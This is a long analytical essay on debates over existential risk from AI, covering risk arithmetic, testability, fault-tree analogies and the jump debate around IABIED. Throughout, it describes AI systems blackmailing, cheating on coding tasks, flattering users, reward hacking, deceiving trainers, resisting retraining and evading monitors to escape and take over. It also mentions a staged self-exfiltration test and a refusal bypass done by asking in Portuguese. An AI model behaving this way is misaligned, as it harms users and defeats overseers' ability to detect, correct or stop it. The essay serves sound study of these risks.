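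In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept rival AI systems as a fifth way to survive. If it had a 50 per cent chance of working after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's risk would halve to about 3 per cent. Grossi calculates that adding four such ways instead of one would lower the risk to 0.4 per cent.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method with estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. Something unlisted could keep the friend away, but it rarely does. This comparison is too reassuring, because people know from experience why friends miss parties but have no experience of a society living alongside superhuman AI. The same lack of experience affects Dung's floor, which holds only if the probabilities for the listed catastrophes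 are not too high.

### The same outcomes described in two ways

Soares describes survival as requiring several conditions to hold together, while Cappelen and colleagues describe it as requiring only one of several. Neither form is more correct in general. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* classifies Soares's model of risk as disjunctive and an earlier one by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith as conjunctive, but notes that both types simplify and that real disasters can mix the two.

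Suppose that a catastrophe happens if AI systems are misaligned and oversight fails, or if institutions stop serving people. Let the chance of misalignment be 50 per cent, the chance that oversight fails 40 per cent, and the chance that institutions stop serving people 10 per cent, all independent. These three questions have eight possible combinations of answers. Five end in catastrophe and three in survival, so a pessimist could say that there are more ways to fail than to survive. Yet the probability of survival is

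(1 − 0.5 × 0.4) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.72.

An optimist could describe the same world by saying that humanity has two defences against misaligned AI, and that both must fail before the AI can do the most harm. This description is also true, and the risk is still 28 per cent. We can't judge the risk by counting combinations unless we also know how probable each one is.

Sotala seems to have recognised this symmetry early. In an online discussion of the *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* posts, Sotala agreed that proposals for making AI safe could also form a disjunction, since any one of them might succeed.

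Soares and Cappelen and colleagues can also fit into one model. Soares assumes that humanity faces an alignment problem under time pressure, so both plateaus have already failed in his model. His requirements can describe what alignment would take. If alignment needs five independent successes, each with an 80 per cent chance, it has a 33 per cent chance of working. With the alignment fan's figures for the other safeguards, the total risk is 29 per cent. A long list of requirements for one safeguard doesn't make catastrophe likely if another safeguard might still work. The important disagreement is about whether one success can make up for another failure, and how likely each success is.

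### Would each argument stand on its own?

How much a new route adds to the total risk depends on how likely it is when the existing routes don't happen. Suppose the sudden route has a 20 per cent chance. If a second route has a 10 per cent chance in the remaining 80 per cent of cases, it adds 8 percentage points. But if it mostly shares the sudden route's causes, its chance in those cases may be only 2 per cent, which would add 1.6 points.

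Ngo put a similar test to Dai, who had called the arguments for AI risk "highly disjunctive", early in the COVID-19 pandemic. He asked how hard Dai had tried to imagine each argument assuming the others were false, and whether the remaining arguments would still be convincing if Yudkowsky were wrong about intelligence explosions and Christiano were wrong about influence-seeking systems. Ngo suspected that the few well-developed arguments made the rest seem more credible. He added that if the weaker arguments shared premises with the stronger ones, they were not really disjunctive.

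Dai answered that he had considered this. If Yudkowsky was wrong, there would be no intelligence explosion, and if Christiano was wrong, someone would succeed in building AI that tried to do what its users wanted. Dai had written many of his arguments for that situation, to describe what might go wrong even with obedient AI, for example if people gained enormous power before working out what they valued. Ngo accepted the answer and withdrew his questions.

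Ngo still demanded better support for Dai's arguments, and he placed the burden of proof on the person proposing a new way for the world to end. He thought that almost all arguments about the future are bad, partly because they have to invent new concepts, and that an argument deserves moderate confidence only after people have examined its assumptions closely. Most of Dai's arguments had not received even one critical blog post.

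Dai instead assumed that the damage civilisation could do to itself had generally grown with its power, as the world wars and nuclear weapons showed. He therefore thought superhuman AI would be dangerous unless people knew exactly what they were doing. He also worried less about extinction than about civilisation surviving but wasting most of its potential. Dai thought the pandemic showed how badly societies respond to obvious danger, while Ngo was slightly encouraged that democracies had managed to impose lockdowns and keep essential services running.

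Dai then offered three short posts as arguments, and Ngo found most of them too abstract to assess. One suggested that AI systems would coordinate so easily that countries might have to put all their resources under one AI to stay competitive. Ngo replied that differences in the systems' intelligence would probably matter more, and that people would hesitate to trust one system with everything. He found a warning about AI manipulating people's values more sensible, but thought it needed much more work to establish an existential risk. He imagined someone a thousand years ago insisting that the future depended on progress in "metatheology", and asked how we could tell that our own concepts were any better.

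Ngo's demand matters because small errors in the estimate for each route can add up to a large error in the total. Thirty independent routes with a 1 per cent chance each give a total risk of 26 per cent. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance, the total is 3 per cent. Few people can tell which of these figures a barely examined argument deserves, so the total is of little use until someone has examined the individual routes. Dai's reply shows that at least some of his arguments could hold even if the better-known ones fail, as they must to add much to the case. Judging how much they add requires the detailed work that Ngo asked for, which Dai said he was too lazy and too easily distracted to write out in full.

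## The view that many routes make the case harder to test

Ngo wanted defenders to examine each route more closely before adding it to the total. Other critics make the more basic complaint that nothing anyone could observe before a catastrophe would count against the list as a whole.

### Explanations after the fact

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make this complaint most forcefully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They mainly criticize one book, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they chose because they could find no standard argument that unites the people who worry about AI.

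Barnett and colleagues summarize the book as claiming that current training methods give AI systems preferences very different from ours, and that such systems would kill everyone once they were powerful enough. They think a theory about current training methods should predict something about the systems those methods have already produced, though they do not ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They call a theory that predicts only what future superintelligent systems will do "functionally unfalsifiable".

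Yudkowsky and Soares do cite existing systems in an online appendix to the book, which lists six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users, and says a theory of "alien drives" predicts them. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are rare and distinctly human. Most of the time the systems are friendly, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider weak evidence because developers trained them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office of trying to poison everyone. They argue that many motives would explain the cookies, but murder isn't a plausible one without specific evidence.

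Bad behaviour can reasonably count for more than good behaviour as evidence of an AI's drives. Suppose a system with alien drives would behave well in 90 per cent of interactions, and a system with decent ones in 99 per cent. Someone who starts out thinking alien drives are 50 per cent likely should lower that to about 48 per cent after one good interaction, but raise it to about 91 per cent after one bad one. Ten good interactions in a row, if each is an independent test, should lower it from 50 to about 28 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares could ignore good behaviour only if a system with alien drives would behave well as often as a decent one, and in that case bad behaviour would not support their theory either.

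Barnett and colleagues also say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would make such capable systems friendly, and that the two have always described new evidence as compatible with their theory. The blogger SE Gyges, in *Against doom and pause AI*, says pessimists should have changed their minds when it turned out that advanced AI needs far too much computing power to emerge from somebody's basement and that language models learn human values fairly easily. One commenter replied that the standard story had already moved from a basement to a leading AI company, where misalignment gradually becomes harder to notice.

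People should revise a theory when part of it fails, though critics see that reply as changing the claim to avoid refutation. The revision is fair if its proponents now consider the old story less likely and the new one makes predictions of its own, but an overall level of alarm that never changes is reason for suspicion.

The criticism applies less well to the slower routes. Barnett and colleagues say that the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems. One of their examples is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. That is the mechanism in Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, published in 2019. The proxy route therefore has some support by their own standard, although the precedent is only for the mechanism and not for the catastrophe.

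They also expect AI systems to spend a long time in a middle range of power. Their example of that range is Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot take over the world. They think people will find and repair faults in AI systems during this period. If they are right about the middle range, the slower routes should also be easier to test than the sudden one, because more would go wrong in public before a catastrophe.

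One reader objected that Barnett and colleagues demanded the wrong kind of evidence. The reader argued that if someone can describe a strategy by which a more capable AI would deceive its trainers, that is a reason for concern even if current systems can't carry it out. This is true, but such an argument mainly shows that deception is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is nearly certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods, and the possibility of deception alone can't justify that much confidence.

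### Gaining probability by saying less

The philosopher Karl Popper had a similar worry about theories that were popular in his youth. He recalled that his friends admired Marx, Freud and Adler because their theories seemed to explain practically everything in their fields. In *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) treated this as a weakness. He preferred Einstein's theory of gravity, which would have been in serious trouble if astronomers had found in 1919 that starlight did not bend near the Sun.

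Elsewhere in the same book, Popper pointed out that the more content a statement has, the less probable it is. "It will rain on Friday" is less probable than "it will rain this week", which is less probable than "it will rain this year". In most places the last statement is almost certain, because it has almost no content. Popper concluded that high probability can't be an aim of science, since scientists could achieve it by asserting very little. They are more interested in theories with a lot of content, which could therefore fail in many ways.

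A list of routes gains probability in the same way. Suppose someone gives the sudden route a 5 per cent chance, then adds other routes joined by "or" until the total reaches 20 per cent. The extra 15 points may be justified, but they don't show that the theory has passed any tests.

*Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* calls arguments "bad" if they rest on many claims with little evidence, and "weak" if they rest on little more than the ideas that AI will be powerful and that powerful systems can do unpredictable things. Yet it still puts the chance of doom at between 2 and 20 per cent, which most people would consider alarming for any other technology.

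Popper was describing what scientists want from a theory, but someone deciding whether to insure a house wants to know the chance of a fire from any cause. A bold theory about the toaster would have more content but be less useful, so a broad claim is the right one to assess for such decisions. But insurers can check their estimates against thousands of fires, and nobody can do that for existential catastrophes.

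### Losing a route and adding another

People who call the case unfalsifiable often combine several complaints, one of which is that refuting a single route does not refute the others. That is true, but repairing an aircraft's faulty rudder also doesn't show that its engines are safe, and nobody concludes from this that aviation safety is unfalsifiable. If the list of routes is finite, critics can examine them one at a time. They have a legitimate complaint only if a route is refuted and defenders of the case still report the same total risk, without new evidence about the other routes.

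A better objection is that defenders can always add another route. According to *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the Mechanize essay, Barnett and Erdil suspect motivated reasoning because people reach the same conclusion by so many different arguments. Erdil contrasts this with economists, who mostly give the same few reasons for thinking that tariffs are harmful.

The response calls tariffs a cherry-picked example, because economists have enormous amounts of data about them. People in a young field may agree about a result before they agree about its cause. A decade ago, for instance, many AI researchers expected human-level AI soon but disagreed about which method would produce it. Sceptics about AI risk also disagree with each other. Some think alignment will be easy, while others expect it to be hard but think people will be able to control misaligned systems.

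The suspicion is still reasonable, because the number of arguments is poor evidence when people have gone looking for them. Someone already convinced that AI will be catastrophic will notice new ways for it to go wrong and may spend less time looking for ways for it to go right. A long list could result from a large danger or from a thorough search, and finding out which requires examining each route closely, as Ngo asked.

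### No date

Many versions of the case also give no date. This makes them very hard to refute, because even a small yearly risk adds up to a large one over a thousand years, as in the earlier oversight example. Someone could be nearly certain that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe and still expect the next decade to be fairly safe.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that predicted dates varied so much that readers could question whether the predictions were useful, and that the literature was unclear about which warning signs people should look for. In their view, people can judge how plausible these predicted futures are but can't prove or disprove them.

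That conclusion is too broad, because some authors do give dates. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His premises include that it is practically possible to build AI capable of this by then, and that if people can build it, they will. Most of today's adults will not live to 2100, but they can see whether AI is approaching the abilities that the first premise requires.

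A forecaster who sets a date for a prediction has to lower the estimate as time passes without the event. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 20 per cent chance over the next 20 years, spread evenly at one percentage point a year. After ten years without one, the chance for the remaining ten should be about 11 per cent, which is 10 of the 90 percentage points not yet ruled out. A forecaster who still says "20 per cent within 20 years" at that point may have good reasons, but has made a new forecast and should explain why.

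### From extinction to disempowerment

The last complaint is that critics who spend years arguing against extinction may then hear that people could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe. In the discussion of Gyges's post, one commenter complained that people answer arguments against certain extinction by talking about possible extinction or probable dystopia. *Varieties of doom* distinguishes seven outcomes that people call "doom", including extinction caused by an AI successor species and a feeling that machines do everything better. Its author thinks that people who stop believing in one of these often transfer their anxiety to another, and that this is partly why debates change so few minds.

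Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three outcomes that need different evidence:

- **Human extinction** means that no living humans remain. Evidence that AI could kill billions of people is not enough, because people live in many different places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees.
- **Irreversible civilisational collapse** means that people may survive but permanently lose the ability to maintain or rebuild a civilisation with a worthwhile future. A collapse that lasts for centuries might still be reversible.
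- **Permanent human disempowerment** means that people lose meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. They may be numerous and rich.

The critics are partly wrong about the history. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential catastrophe already included the permanent loss of humanity's potential, long before most of the slower stories appeared. But more of the argument now depends on the part of the definition that goes beyond extinction, and the critics are right that a single total can hide this change. If someone once gave extinction 10 per cent and disempowerment without extinction 2 per cent, but now gives them 4 and 8 per cent, the total is still 12 per cent. Yet their estimate of the chance of extinction has fallen by more than half, which matters to anyone mainly worried about dying.

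Forecasts of permanent disempowerment are also hard to test because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, failing to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that a loss is permanent. Even if people had completely lost control by 2060, an observer in 2100 could not be sure that they would never regain it. Such forecasts therefore need an observable substitute, for example whether governments can still replace the AI systems that run their public services.

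### Testing the parts

Individual routes involve more specific claims than the list does, so people can examine them separately. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) examines the argument that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity in the process. He finds that it needs a strong version of the claim that very different goals all give a system reasons to seek power, and he argues that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough. If he is right, his paper weakens the case for the sudden route and for Part II of *What failure looks like*, but not for the disempowerment route, which does not require AI systems to seek power.

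Thorstad tests whether the reasoning works, but other claims have to be tested by observation. A common defence is that people can sometimes predict an ending without predicting the steps. A beginner playing a chess champion can be confident of losing without knowing a single move. But that confidence comes from the record of past games between beginners and champions, and there is no such record for superhuman AI. People who can predict an ending can usually predict some of the steps too. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it should appear next week.

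A claim may be true even if nobody can test it in time. The response to Barnett and colleagues concludes that arguments for a high risk are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but adds that this does not make them wrong. If a claim is untestable, so is its denial, and being untestable cannot be evidence against both. The critics are confident that people will repair AI systems as they go, but that is also hard to test, because repairs to today's weaker systems may not work on systems that can resist them. Both sides therefore have a reason to be less confident.

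Dated probabilities make it possible to compare the two sides. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A pessimist might, for example, give each of ten early signs an 80 per cent chance of appearing by 2030, and an optimist might give each 30 per cent.

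| Signs that appear by 2030 | Pessimist's average score | Optimist's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Predictions of extinction itself are much harder to score. *Memetic Judo #1* points out that a prediction of human extinction can be correct only once, and nobody would be left to record it. The long history of failed doomsday predictions is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Bets have the same problem, because the person who bets on extinction can never collect. A reader discussing the Mechanize essay offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines or their supposed implications. That bet is more practical because both people could be alive when it ends.

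### How nuclear engineers test an "or" claim

Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the chance of disasters. They often use a fault tree, which starts with an accident and works backwards through its possible causes, joining them with "or" and "and". A reactor core might melt if the plant loses outside power and both backup generators fail, or if a pipe breaks and the emergency pumps fail. A full assessment contains a very large number of these combinations.

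Suppose outside power fails once in 20 years on average, and each generator fails to start one time in 50. If the generators fail independently, the yearly chance of a meltdown by this route is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00002,

or one in 50,000. With 400 such reactors, the world would expect one of these accidents every 125 years. Nobody could wait that long to check the estimate.

Engineers can check its parts much sooner. If 400 reactors have two generators each and engineers start every generator once a month, they run 9,600 tests a year and should see about 192 failures. If they see 600, each generator is about three times as likely to fail as they thought, and this route is nearly ten times as likely, because it requires both generators to fail.

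Engineers can also check the fault tree against near-accidents. It implies that outside power and exactly one generator should fail together about eight times a decade across the 400 reactors. If this happened 30 times in a decade, the assessment would be wrong even though no reactor had melted. These near-accidents should be almost a hundred times as common as the accident, so engineers can learn from them within a few years.

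Such a record is useful only if people act on it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. In March 1979, a similar sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania while the reactor was near full power, and about half the core melted. American regulators then began to examine reports of smaller incidents systematically and to estimate how close each had come to damaging a reactor core.

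Engineers can also make mistakes by assuming that failures are independent. If one generator failure in ten has a cause that disables both generators, the route in the example becomes nearly six times as likely. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors. AI safeguards that rely on similar models could also share weaknesses.

### What the records for AI would be

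For AI, Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring the steps between a dangerous action and a disaster. Researchers could measure how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time to act, how often they then stop it, and how often essential services recover after an AI system disrupts them. These measurements would be the equivalent of tests on generators.

Suppose a company stages 500 attempts by an AI system to copy itself to an outside computer. Monitors catch 450 in time, and staff stop 405 of those. Each safeguard works 90 per cent of the time, but 95 attempts, or 19 per cent, still succeed. If the company had predicted that only 5 per cent would succeed, it would have learned that its safety case was wrong without a real escape. Sienicki and Sienicki add that such results mean little unless the company reports the tasks, the system's permissions, the period of the test and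 what counted as success. The company should also count false alarms, because staff may start to ignore a monitor that raises too many.

The equivalent of a near-accident would be a case in which an AI system did something dangerous and several safeguards failed before one worked. A useful record would include how many safeguards were left. It would also need to include how many systems were in use and for how long, because ten incidents among a thousand systems are much more worrying than ten among a billion. Companies would have to report incidents that embarrassed them, and outsiders would need some way to check the reports.

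Testing the disempowerment route requires different records, since every AI system might be working as intended. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people keep meaningful control if they retain expertise, workable alternatives and the ability to challenge decisions. An organisation could test this with drills: a tax office might try to work for a week without its AI systems, or to replace one supplier with another, and publish the cost and the delay. It would support Kulveit and colleagues' account if such drills became harder every year, even while the economy grew, and count against it if they stayed easy as people gave AI more work.

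The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Unlike a generator, an AI system may recognise a test and behave better during it. Engineers can use the same type of generator for decades, but AI companies often replace their models within months, so failure rates measured on older models may not apply to current ones. Recovering from a local failure is also much easier than recovering from a global one. With good records, people could therefore test the early steps of a route fairly well, but they would still have to rely on argument for the last ones.

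### Keeping the list testable

A list of routes stays testable if its defenders write it down before the evidence comes in and give each route its own probability, date and early signs. They should also say which of the three outcomes each route leads to. They can add routes later, but should mark them as additions and not count evidence from before the addition as a successful prediction. Reserving some probability for routes nobody has described yet would help, because a new idea then wouldn't automatically raise the total.

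Grace and Young's list of ten arguments meets part of this standard, because it is fixed and gives objections to individual arguments. In the discussion of the list, one reader suggested asking people how likely they would think a catastrophe was if they had seen only one of the arguments, with options from 0.01 to 90 per cent. The answers would show which arguments people find convincing, but they would not include dates or early signs.

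An early sign is useful only if it is more likely when the route is real than when it isn't. Suppose defenders give a route a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe by 2050. They say a particular sign has an 80 per cent chance of appearing by 2030 if that catastrophe is coming, and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. The probability of catastrophe should then rise to about 23 per cent if the sign appears and fall to about 3 per cent if it doesn't. Critics who expect people to repair AI systems as they go should publish their own figures for the same signs, since they may disagree about what each sign would mean. Both sides should leave a sign off the list if they agree that it is equally likely whether or not the route is real.

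## Does the argument still need a jump?

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, 2026). This is a much stronger conclusion than that of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Adamczewski thought even Bostrom's conclusion needed a sudden jump in capability. Yudkowsky says his argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, but several reviewers who also worry about AI think it does.

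The book argues that developers can't simply put the right values into AI systems, because they grow them through training instead of writing them line by line. Training gives the systems strange goals of their own, and, as Bostrom argued, most goals give an AI reasons to seek power. Humanity has only one chance to get the values right, because the first failure with a superintelligence would kill everyone.

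Three chapters illustrate this with a story. A company called Galvanic leaves its new AI, Sable, to think for sixteen hours overnight. One recent advance lets Sable do far more thinking in parallel, and another lets it reason in long lists of numbers instead of words. Sable works out how to get around its training not to escape the data centre, and takes over the world within months.

### Collier's objection

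In her review *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier (2025) argued that both the near-certainty of doom and the claim that humanity gets "one shot" depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities, an assumption the book never defends. She counted two sentences about fast takeoff in the introduction. People would face superintelligence blind only if it were so different from existing AI that studying existing AI could teach them nothing useful. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she thinks people will get more than one shot.

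She added that AI had so far improved fairly predictably. It had already been between the village idiot and Einstein on Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence for years, though he had expected it to cross that gap almost at once.

*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects several complaints from other reviewers who noticed the same gap. The blogger Scott Alexander, who recommended the book to general readers, thought Yudkowsky and Soares really do imagine a single AI that "wakes up" and becomes dangerous too fast for anyone to notice. He had argued with them about this before and still didn't understand why they believed it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak thought they were assuming a sharp threshold between AI that is superintelligent and AI that is not.

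### Harms's reply

Max Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), he answered that an intelligence explosion is plausible but that the book's central argument doesn't need one. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote a story in which Sable can't improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only after people have lost control. They also say they could have told it with thousands of AI systems instead of one.

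Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid discovered so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers already have spacecraft and a lot of useful knowledge, but they still get one shot because a miss would have global, lethal and irreversible effects. On this account, "one shot" describes the consequences of failure and doesn't imply that earlier work was useless.

He accepted that a slow approach would help, because people could learn from the failures of weaker systems. But a weak AI that tries to take over and fails doesn't give anyone experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

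In a follow-up comment, Collier agreed that she had been wrong to say the book's argument depended on an intelligence explosion. She still thought it needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems. She would have accepted a book arguing that the chance of everyone dying was unacceptably high, but she objected to the claim that everyone definitely will die.

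They also disagreed about whether Sable's story contains a jump. Collier pointed out that "a new sort of mind" begins to think overnight and immediately finds a plan that no earlier model could have carried out. A reader replied that the book describes models from 2024 already having thoughts about avoiding retraining, and that Sable is the first clever enough to act on them. This reader thought three large advances in one generation would be unusual but not magical, since real models have improved through similar combinations. Another reader noted that Sable later develops a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and defeats Galvanic's monitoring. That is a jump in one important respect, although a smaller change could also have broken the monitoring.

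Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, raised a more practical objection in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He wrote that engineers would probably increase the parallel thinking in stages instead of all at once. But he thought that if the company was as careless as he expects, the gradual version would probably not have gone well either. This supports Harms on the narrow point that a story like Sable's can end badly without a jump if the people in it ignore what they could have learned.

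### A smooth curve with a point of no return

Collier and Harms are partly talking about different things. Collier means a jump in capability. Harms means a threshold that AI can cross without such a jump, after which people can no longer recover from a failure.

Suppose capability c rises steadily, and the chance that an AI would succeed if it tried to take over is

P = 1 / (1 + e^((50 − c)/5)).

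This is a smooth S-shaped curve. The table shows how quickly AI would climb it at two different speeds.

| Capability | Chance that a takeover attempt succeeds | Month reached, at 1 point a month | Month reached, at 10 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2% | 30 | 3 |
| 40 | 12% | 40 | 4 |
| 50 | 50% | 50 | 5 |
| 60 | 88% | 60 | 6 |
| 70 | 98% | 70 | 7 |

At the slower speed, an attempt's chance of success never rises by more than about 5 percentage points in a month, but people would still go from almost always surviving an attempt in month 30 to almost never surviving one in month 70. Harms is therefore right that gradual progress doesn't remove the point of no return. At the faster speed, the same change takes 4 months instead of 40. If people need a year to understand a failure and repair its cause, they couldn't finish in that time, so the change would be little different from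 a jump for them.

A commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* (Kulveit, 2022) made this point with the more extreme example of an AI that goes from the level of a preschool child to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit answered that if the change is continuous, developers can still stop halfway. They can do so only if they are watching closely and have already decided what would make them stop.

Smooth progress does make a failed first attempt more likely. The AI in the earlier example, which revolts once its chance of success exceeds 25 per cent, would do so at a capability of about 45 and fail nearly three times out of four. If a new training method instead took capability from 30 straight to 70, the AI would go from having no reason to revolt to being almost sure of winning. But even with smooth progress, an AI that expected to remain in use could wait for better odds, though it would have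 less reason to wait if its developers were about to replace it.

The threshold also depends on people. In her follow-up, Collier argued that no particular level of intelligence lets a system conquer the world, because success depends on how others respond. Biologists had also told her that an AI couldn't develop the kind of biotechnology in such stories without many slow experiments. In the formula, better defences would replace 50 with a higher number. If that number rose by half a point a month while capability rose by one, AI would reach even odds in month 100 instead of month 50, and if it rose as fast as capability, AI would never reach even odds.

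Kulveit hopes for something like a world that grows more capable while no single AI ever becomes able to kill everyone. One commenter doubted that people could achieve this, because they would need defences against engineered plagues, attacks on power grids, attempts to provoke a nuclear war and much else. Some of these defences may be harder to build than the corresponding weapons. Defenders also have to obey laws and may not trust their own AI. The commenter found it hard to imagine an army giving an AI access to the computers that control its nuclear weapons, even to protect those computers from hackers.

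### Do the lessons carry over?

A point of no return makes the first serious failure fatal without making it likely. Christiano had drawn this distinction three years before the book appeared. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything from experiments and failures before it. He accepted the first claim and rejected the second.

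Yudkowsky had made the first claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thought people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but were not on course to solve it in time on the first critical try. His own argument therefore depends on how much people can learn before that try.

*Continuity Assumptions* relies on the premise that gradual progress should produce early AI systems that deceive clumsily. Developers who regularly test for deception could study these systems, try out remedies and show others that the danger is real.

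Yudkowsky answered with an analogy in a discussion under *The Problem*. Someone raising a dragon in a city can gain plenty of experience while it is small. One day it will be able to burn the city down, and the owner will then find out whether lessons from a baby dragon apply to an adult. Even if the dragon takes ten years to grow up instead of one day, or the city has a hundred dragons instead of one, people still have to take lessons they learned when mistakes were survivable and apply them when mistakes no longer are.

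Shlegeris replied that two situations can differ and still be alike in the ways that matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He agreed that nobody could remove all the risk, but said the analogy didn't support Yudkowsky's claim that the lessons would probably fail.

He also distinguished an AI's wish to take over from its ability to do so, and saw no strong argument that the two would appear at about the same time. If the wish came much earlier than the ability, researchers could study plotting in systems too weak to succeed, and test whether their remedies worked. If it came much later, people would have the help of very capable AI systems that were not yet plotting against them. In the analogy, the owners could breed dragons for many generations and stop breeding from the treacherous ones while they were still small.

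Another participant gave a better reason for pessimism than the one about dragons. Crash tests are informative because the cars people drive are nearly identical to the ones engineers crash. An AI may be able to tell whether it has a real chance to take over, so testing it is more like testing a satellite that runs one program on the ground and a different one in space. Shlegeris thought researchers could still learn a lot from weaker AI systems, which should be easier to fool. That works only if weaker systems fail for the same reasons as stronger ones.

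Yudkowsky then gave illustrative numbers. Suppose two dozen things change as AI becomes able to kill everyone. People notice early signs of twelve and anticipate another six, but the last six surprise them. He concluded that if two-thirds of their safety measures survive the surprises and one-third fail, everyone dies.

That conclusion follows only if every measure must work. Suppose each of six measures has an independent two-thirds chance of surviving. The chance of success is about 9 per cent if all six must work, but 99.9 per cent if any one is enough. Another participant raised a similar objection, that good safety measures should back one another up. The real chance would lie between these figures, because a change that defeats one monitor may defeat others like it. Shlegeris also doubted that so many things would change together, and if progress were gradual, many of them should change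 one at a time.

The book has a real example of a lesson that did not carry over, which a reader quoted in the argument with Collier. In late 2022, companies trained language models to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, mostly on requests in English. In 2024, users could still get around this by asking in Portuguese. The safeguard failed without a jump in capability because it was narrower than the developers thought. The companies could repair it afterwards, but an equally ordinary oversight could be fatal in a system that could prevent the repair.

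### Aligning each generation with help from the last

In a review that *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes at length, MacAskill argued that the book skips the most important period by moving straight from current models to strong superintelligence. He thinks people will first try to align an AI slightly below human level, then work with it to try to align one at human level, and then work with both to try to align the next. Progress from AI that can automate AI research to true superintelligence could still be very fast, perhaps taking months or years, but people would never have to align a superintelligence on their own.

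In the discussion of *The Problem*, one participant considered AI systems that outperform the best human researchers and devote a fifth of their work to alignment. The participant estimated that in two months these systems might do as much as 10,000 top experts could in about eight years. The estimate assumes that the systems are already almost perfectly aligned, and another participant objected that this takes a large part of the problem for granted.

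The plan also has to work several times in a row. Suppose a single leap from today's AI to superintelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of going well. Ten smaller steps are safer only if each has less than about a 7 per cent chance of going fatally wrong. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of completing all ten is 35 per cent, which is worse than the single leap. At 1 per cent, it is 90 per cent. Smaller steps help if people use each pause to find and repair faults, but do little if they hurry on to the next step.

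Christiano expects AI to speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He also expects developers to train systems continuously as their intelligence rises, so their methods won't have to survive a drastic change all at once. But companies will probably be able to sell useful AI without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific one only somewhat harder.

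### Possible, likely and nearly certain

The argument that an existential catastrophe is possible does not need a jump. It needs AI to cross a point of no return while it has goals that its developers did not intend, and this can happen even if AI capabilities improve smoothly. Collier, Shlegeris and MacAskill all accept that the danger is real. In a comment on Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MacAskill gave a range of 1 to 40 per cent for the existential risk from an AI takeover, and said his own estimates were towards the lower end.

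If "likely" means more likely than not, that conclusion can also hold without a jump, but it needs more support than the book gives it. Its defenders have to show that people would fail to learn enough from weaker systems or to act on what they learned. Informed people disagree about this. In the discussion of *The Problem*, Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 per cent. One participant thought about three years with AI systems near human level would make a takeover roughly a third as likely. In his *Book Review*, Mowshowitz agreed with the book's thesis with the word "probably" added. Without a jump, the case for "likely" therefore depends heavily on how careless one expects companies and governments to be.

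The argument for near-certainty fails as the book presents it. Shlegeris is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built a superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. But he points out that people may build it in a very different world, with years of experience and much more powerful AI to help them. To keep the same conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that none of these differences would save us, and he says the book contains almost nothing about this. Lawfare's review also lists what happens before the first superhuman AI among the questions the book leaves open.

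Harms and Bensinger reply that critics have misunderstood the claim, which is that current work is insufficient, not that it is irrelevant. MacAskill's answer is convincing. He asks how anyone can then be so sure that the work won't be enough, even with help from AI systems close to human level. Someone could be that sure without assuming a jump if, like Soares, they were nearly certain that humanity would handle AI incompetently. But their near-certainty about doom would then rest on a prediction about people, and not on the nature of superintelligence alone.

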